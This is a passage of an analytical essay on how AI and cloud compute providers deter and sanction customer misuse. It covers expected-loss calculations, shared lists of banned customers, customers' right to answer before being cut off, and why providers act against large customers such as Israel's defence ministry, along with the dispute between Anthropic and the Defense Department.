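The loss L includes any fine, the cost of moving to another provider, and the work that stops in the meantime. If p is 5 per cent and L is $200,000, the expected loss is $10,000, which is enough to deter anyone who stands to gain less than that. If the user can easily move to another provider, L might fall to $5,000, which would reduce the expected loss to $250.

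| Chance of getting caught | Loss if caught | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $200,000 | $10,000 |
| 25% | $200,000 | $50,000 |
| 5% | $5,000 | $250 |
| 50% | $5,000 | $2,500 |
| 100% | $5,000 | $5,000 |

Better monitoring cannot make up for a small penalty. If the forbidden job is worth $10,000 and a ban costs the user $5,000, the user still profits even if the provider catches every breach. The operator of the reseller platform behind the chikungunya research was back within days of Anthropic's ban, which suggests that the ban cost the operator little. The same may be true of Unit 8200 if it really had backed up its data.

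The calculation changes if the provider catches the user early enough to take away the gain. The user then profits only when the provider fails to notice, and obeys when pL > (1 − p)G. At a 5 per cent chance of detection, this raises the largest gain the threat can deter only from $10,000 to about $10,500. At 50 per cent, it doubles the limit from $100,000 to $200,000. Early detection helps most with long training runs, which are worth little if the provider stops them halfway, and least with a harmful answer that the user can copy in seconds.

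Many forbidden uses bring in money every month. If the provider has a 5 per cent chance of detecting the use each month, the user can expect to continue for 20 months. A fraud that earns $8,000 a month would bring in $160,000, so the threat of losing $200,000 could deter it. The same threat would not deter a fraud that earns $12,000 a month, which would bring in $240,000.

Real users have to guess p. Publishing cases of abuse may persuade them that the provider is watching closely, but it can also teach them which mistakes to avoid. Some users also care about things other than money. An intelligence agency might accept a large financial loss for information it considers vital, and an honest company might obey even if it knew nobody would check.

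### Shared lists of banned customers

Providers could increase the loss L by telling each other which customers they have banned, much as lenders share records through credit bureaus and India's list of wilful defaulters. In the example, if a shared list raised the loss from $5,000 to $200,000, the expected loss would rise from $250 to $10,000 without any improvement in detection.

The card industry is a closer comparison than credit bureaus, which mostly record whether people repay. Mastercard keeps a list, called MATCH, of merchants whose banks have dropped them for reasons such as fraud. Other banks check the list before agreeing to process a merchant's card payments. An entry stays for five years, and a merchant who wants it removed earlier generally has to persuade the bank that added it.

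A shared list makes mistakes more costly. Suppose a provider wrongly bans ten of its 10,000 honest customers. If each can move to a competitor for $5,000, the mistakes cost them $50,000 in total. If a shared list raises each customer's loss to $200,000, the same mistakes cost $2 million. Providers would therefore need stronger evidence to put someone on a shared list than to close an account, particularly because automated monitoring produces many false alarms.

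The list would also need to record why a provider banned each customer. Otherwise, other providers might treat a company that resold access without permission as a criminal, like one that used a model to steal bank passwords. The reseller broke a commercial rule, and another provider may allow resale, but almost no provider would want a customer that stole passwords.

Competition law is another obstacle, since rivals that agree not to serve a customer may be organising an illegal boycott. However, the US Supreme Court allowed a similar exchange of information in *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925). Builders could order cement at a fixed price for a named construction job. Some ordered the full amount for the same job from several manufacturers, and if the market price rose, they took all the deliveries and used the surplus elsewhere. The manufacturers shared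 details of their contracts and sent checkers to find out how much cement each job needed.

The Court held that sharing this information to prevent fraud was not an unlawful restraint of trade. The manufacturers had also exchanged lists of customers who were behind on their payments, but the government did not prove that they had agreed on how to treat those customers. Later courts have read the decision narrowly, but it still suggests that compute providers would be safer if they shared facts about abuse and each decided for themselves whether to accept a customer.

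Privacy law limits what such a list could contain. A company's name is usually not personal data, but the names of its owners and directors are, and a provider needs those names to recognise a banned customer behind a new company. European data protection law restricts private registers of criminal offences, which a list of people banned for fraud could resemble.

Even a lawful and accurate list would depend on good identity checks. If a banned customer can buy a shell company for $5,000 and open a new account, L falls back to about $5,000.

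### The right to answer

People with bad credit have more formal rights than most banned compute customers. In the United States, consumers can see their credit files and dispute errors, and the credit bureau must normally investigate within 30 days. Companies do not have these rights, so a start-up could not use them to challenge its place on a list of banned compute customers. Indian borrowers can reply twice and ask for a hearing before a bank lists them as wilful defaulters.

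A cloud customer's rights come mainly from its contract, and Google Cloud does not guarantee even its 24-hour correction period. Companies such as Anthropic let banned users appeal, but they decide the appeals themselves. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires hosting companies, including cloud providers, to give reasons when they suspend a customer because its content is illegal or breaks their terms.

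In the disputes over Unit 8200 and Claude, action came before the affected party had a full chance to respond. In its summary, Microsoft mentions giving the ministry a chance to justify its use of services that the company had "disabled", which suggests that the company disabled them first. The Department of Defense gave Anthropic 30 days to appeal a designation that had already taken effect. According to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic reported receiving the Department's decision on reconsideration in June, three months after the designation.

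The courts disagreed about whether this mattered. Lin ruled that Anthropic was entitled to a hearing before the government acted, because the risk of a mistake was serious and there was no urgency. The appeals court concluded that an earlier hearing would not have changed Hegseth's decision, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. In both cases the duty of fairness fell on a government, and an American cloud company has no equivalent constitutional duty to its customers.

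Cutting off a customer before giving notice makes sense if the customer is attacking a hospital's computers, because a week's notice would let the attack continue for another week. It makes less sense when a breach does its damage slowly. In that case, the provider could freeze only the suspicious service, tell the customer what it suspects, and have someone who was not involved in the original decision review the reply within a few days. The customer might still destroy evidence or copy its data during that time, but an honest customer would lose much less than if all its services were cut off without notice.

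### Why a provider would act against a large customer

A provider gives up revenue when it bans a customer, and may gain little in return. Suppose a customer brings in $20 million a year in profit, and the provider thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the customer's misuse will become public and cost the provider $50 million in lawsuits and lost business. The expected cost of keeping the customer is $5 million, so a provider that cared only about money would not ban it.

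Now suppose the misuse depends on one service that earns only $1 million of that profit. Disabling that service is clearly worthwhile if it removes the risk. This may be why providers find partial sanctions attractive when dealing with large customers. Microsoft disabled specific services for Israel's ministry and continued to sell it others. JNS reported that the ministry was expected to renew important contracts with Microsoft, though probably on a smaller scale.

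Microsoft was also under pressure from employees and shareholders. Employees had staged sit-ins and interrupted executives' speeches. In July 2025, 59 shareholders with more than $80 million in shares asked for a report on how well the company detected misuse, according to the investor briefing *Risky Business*. Their stake was tiny in a company worth over $3 trillion, but the request kept the subject before other investors. The following year, IPJC (2026) complained in a shareholder proposal that The Guardian had found the misuse when Microsoft's own checks had not. The Decoder, citing Globes, also mentions possible legal risks in Europe, where some of the data was stored.

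These pressures depend on publicity. A private company that rents chips for a forbidden purpose may never attract a journalist's attention, and the provider's sales staff may prefer not to ask questions that could lose them a commission. A provider that takes enforcement seriously would therefore let people whose pay does not depend on the sale decide whether to investigate or cut off a customer.

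Anthropic had much more to lose by keeping its restrictions. Its agreement with the Department was worth up to $200 million over two years, and the company says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. The Department also had alternatives. Hegseth told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised the concerns Anthropic had, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Department within hours of the Department's break with Anthropic.

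A law that applied the same restriction to every provider would remove much of this disadvantage, as export controls do when they stop all American chip sellers from serving the same customer. Such a law would be harder to pass when the customer is the government itself. Berger warns that if companies cut off security agencies more often, the agencies may stop relying on private providers for such work and run it on their own machines, where no provider could inspect a bill or disable a service.
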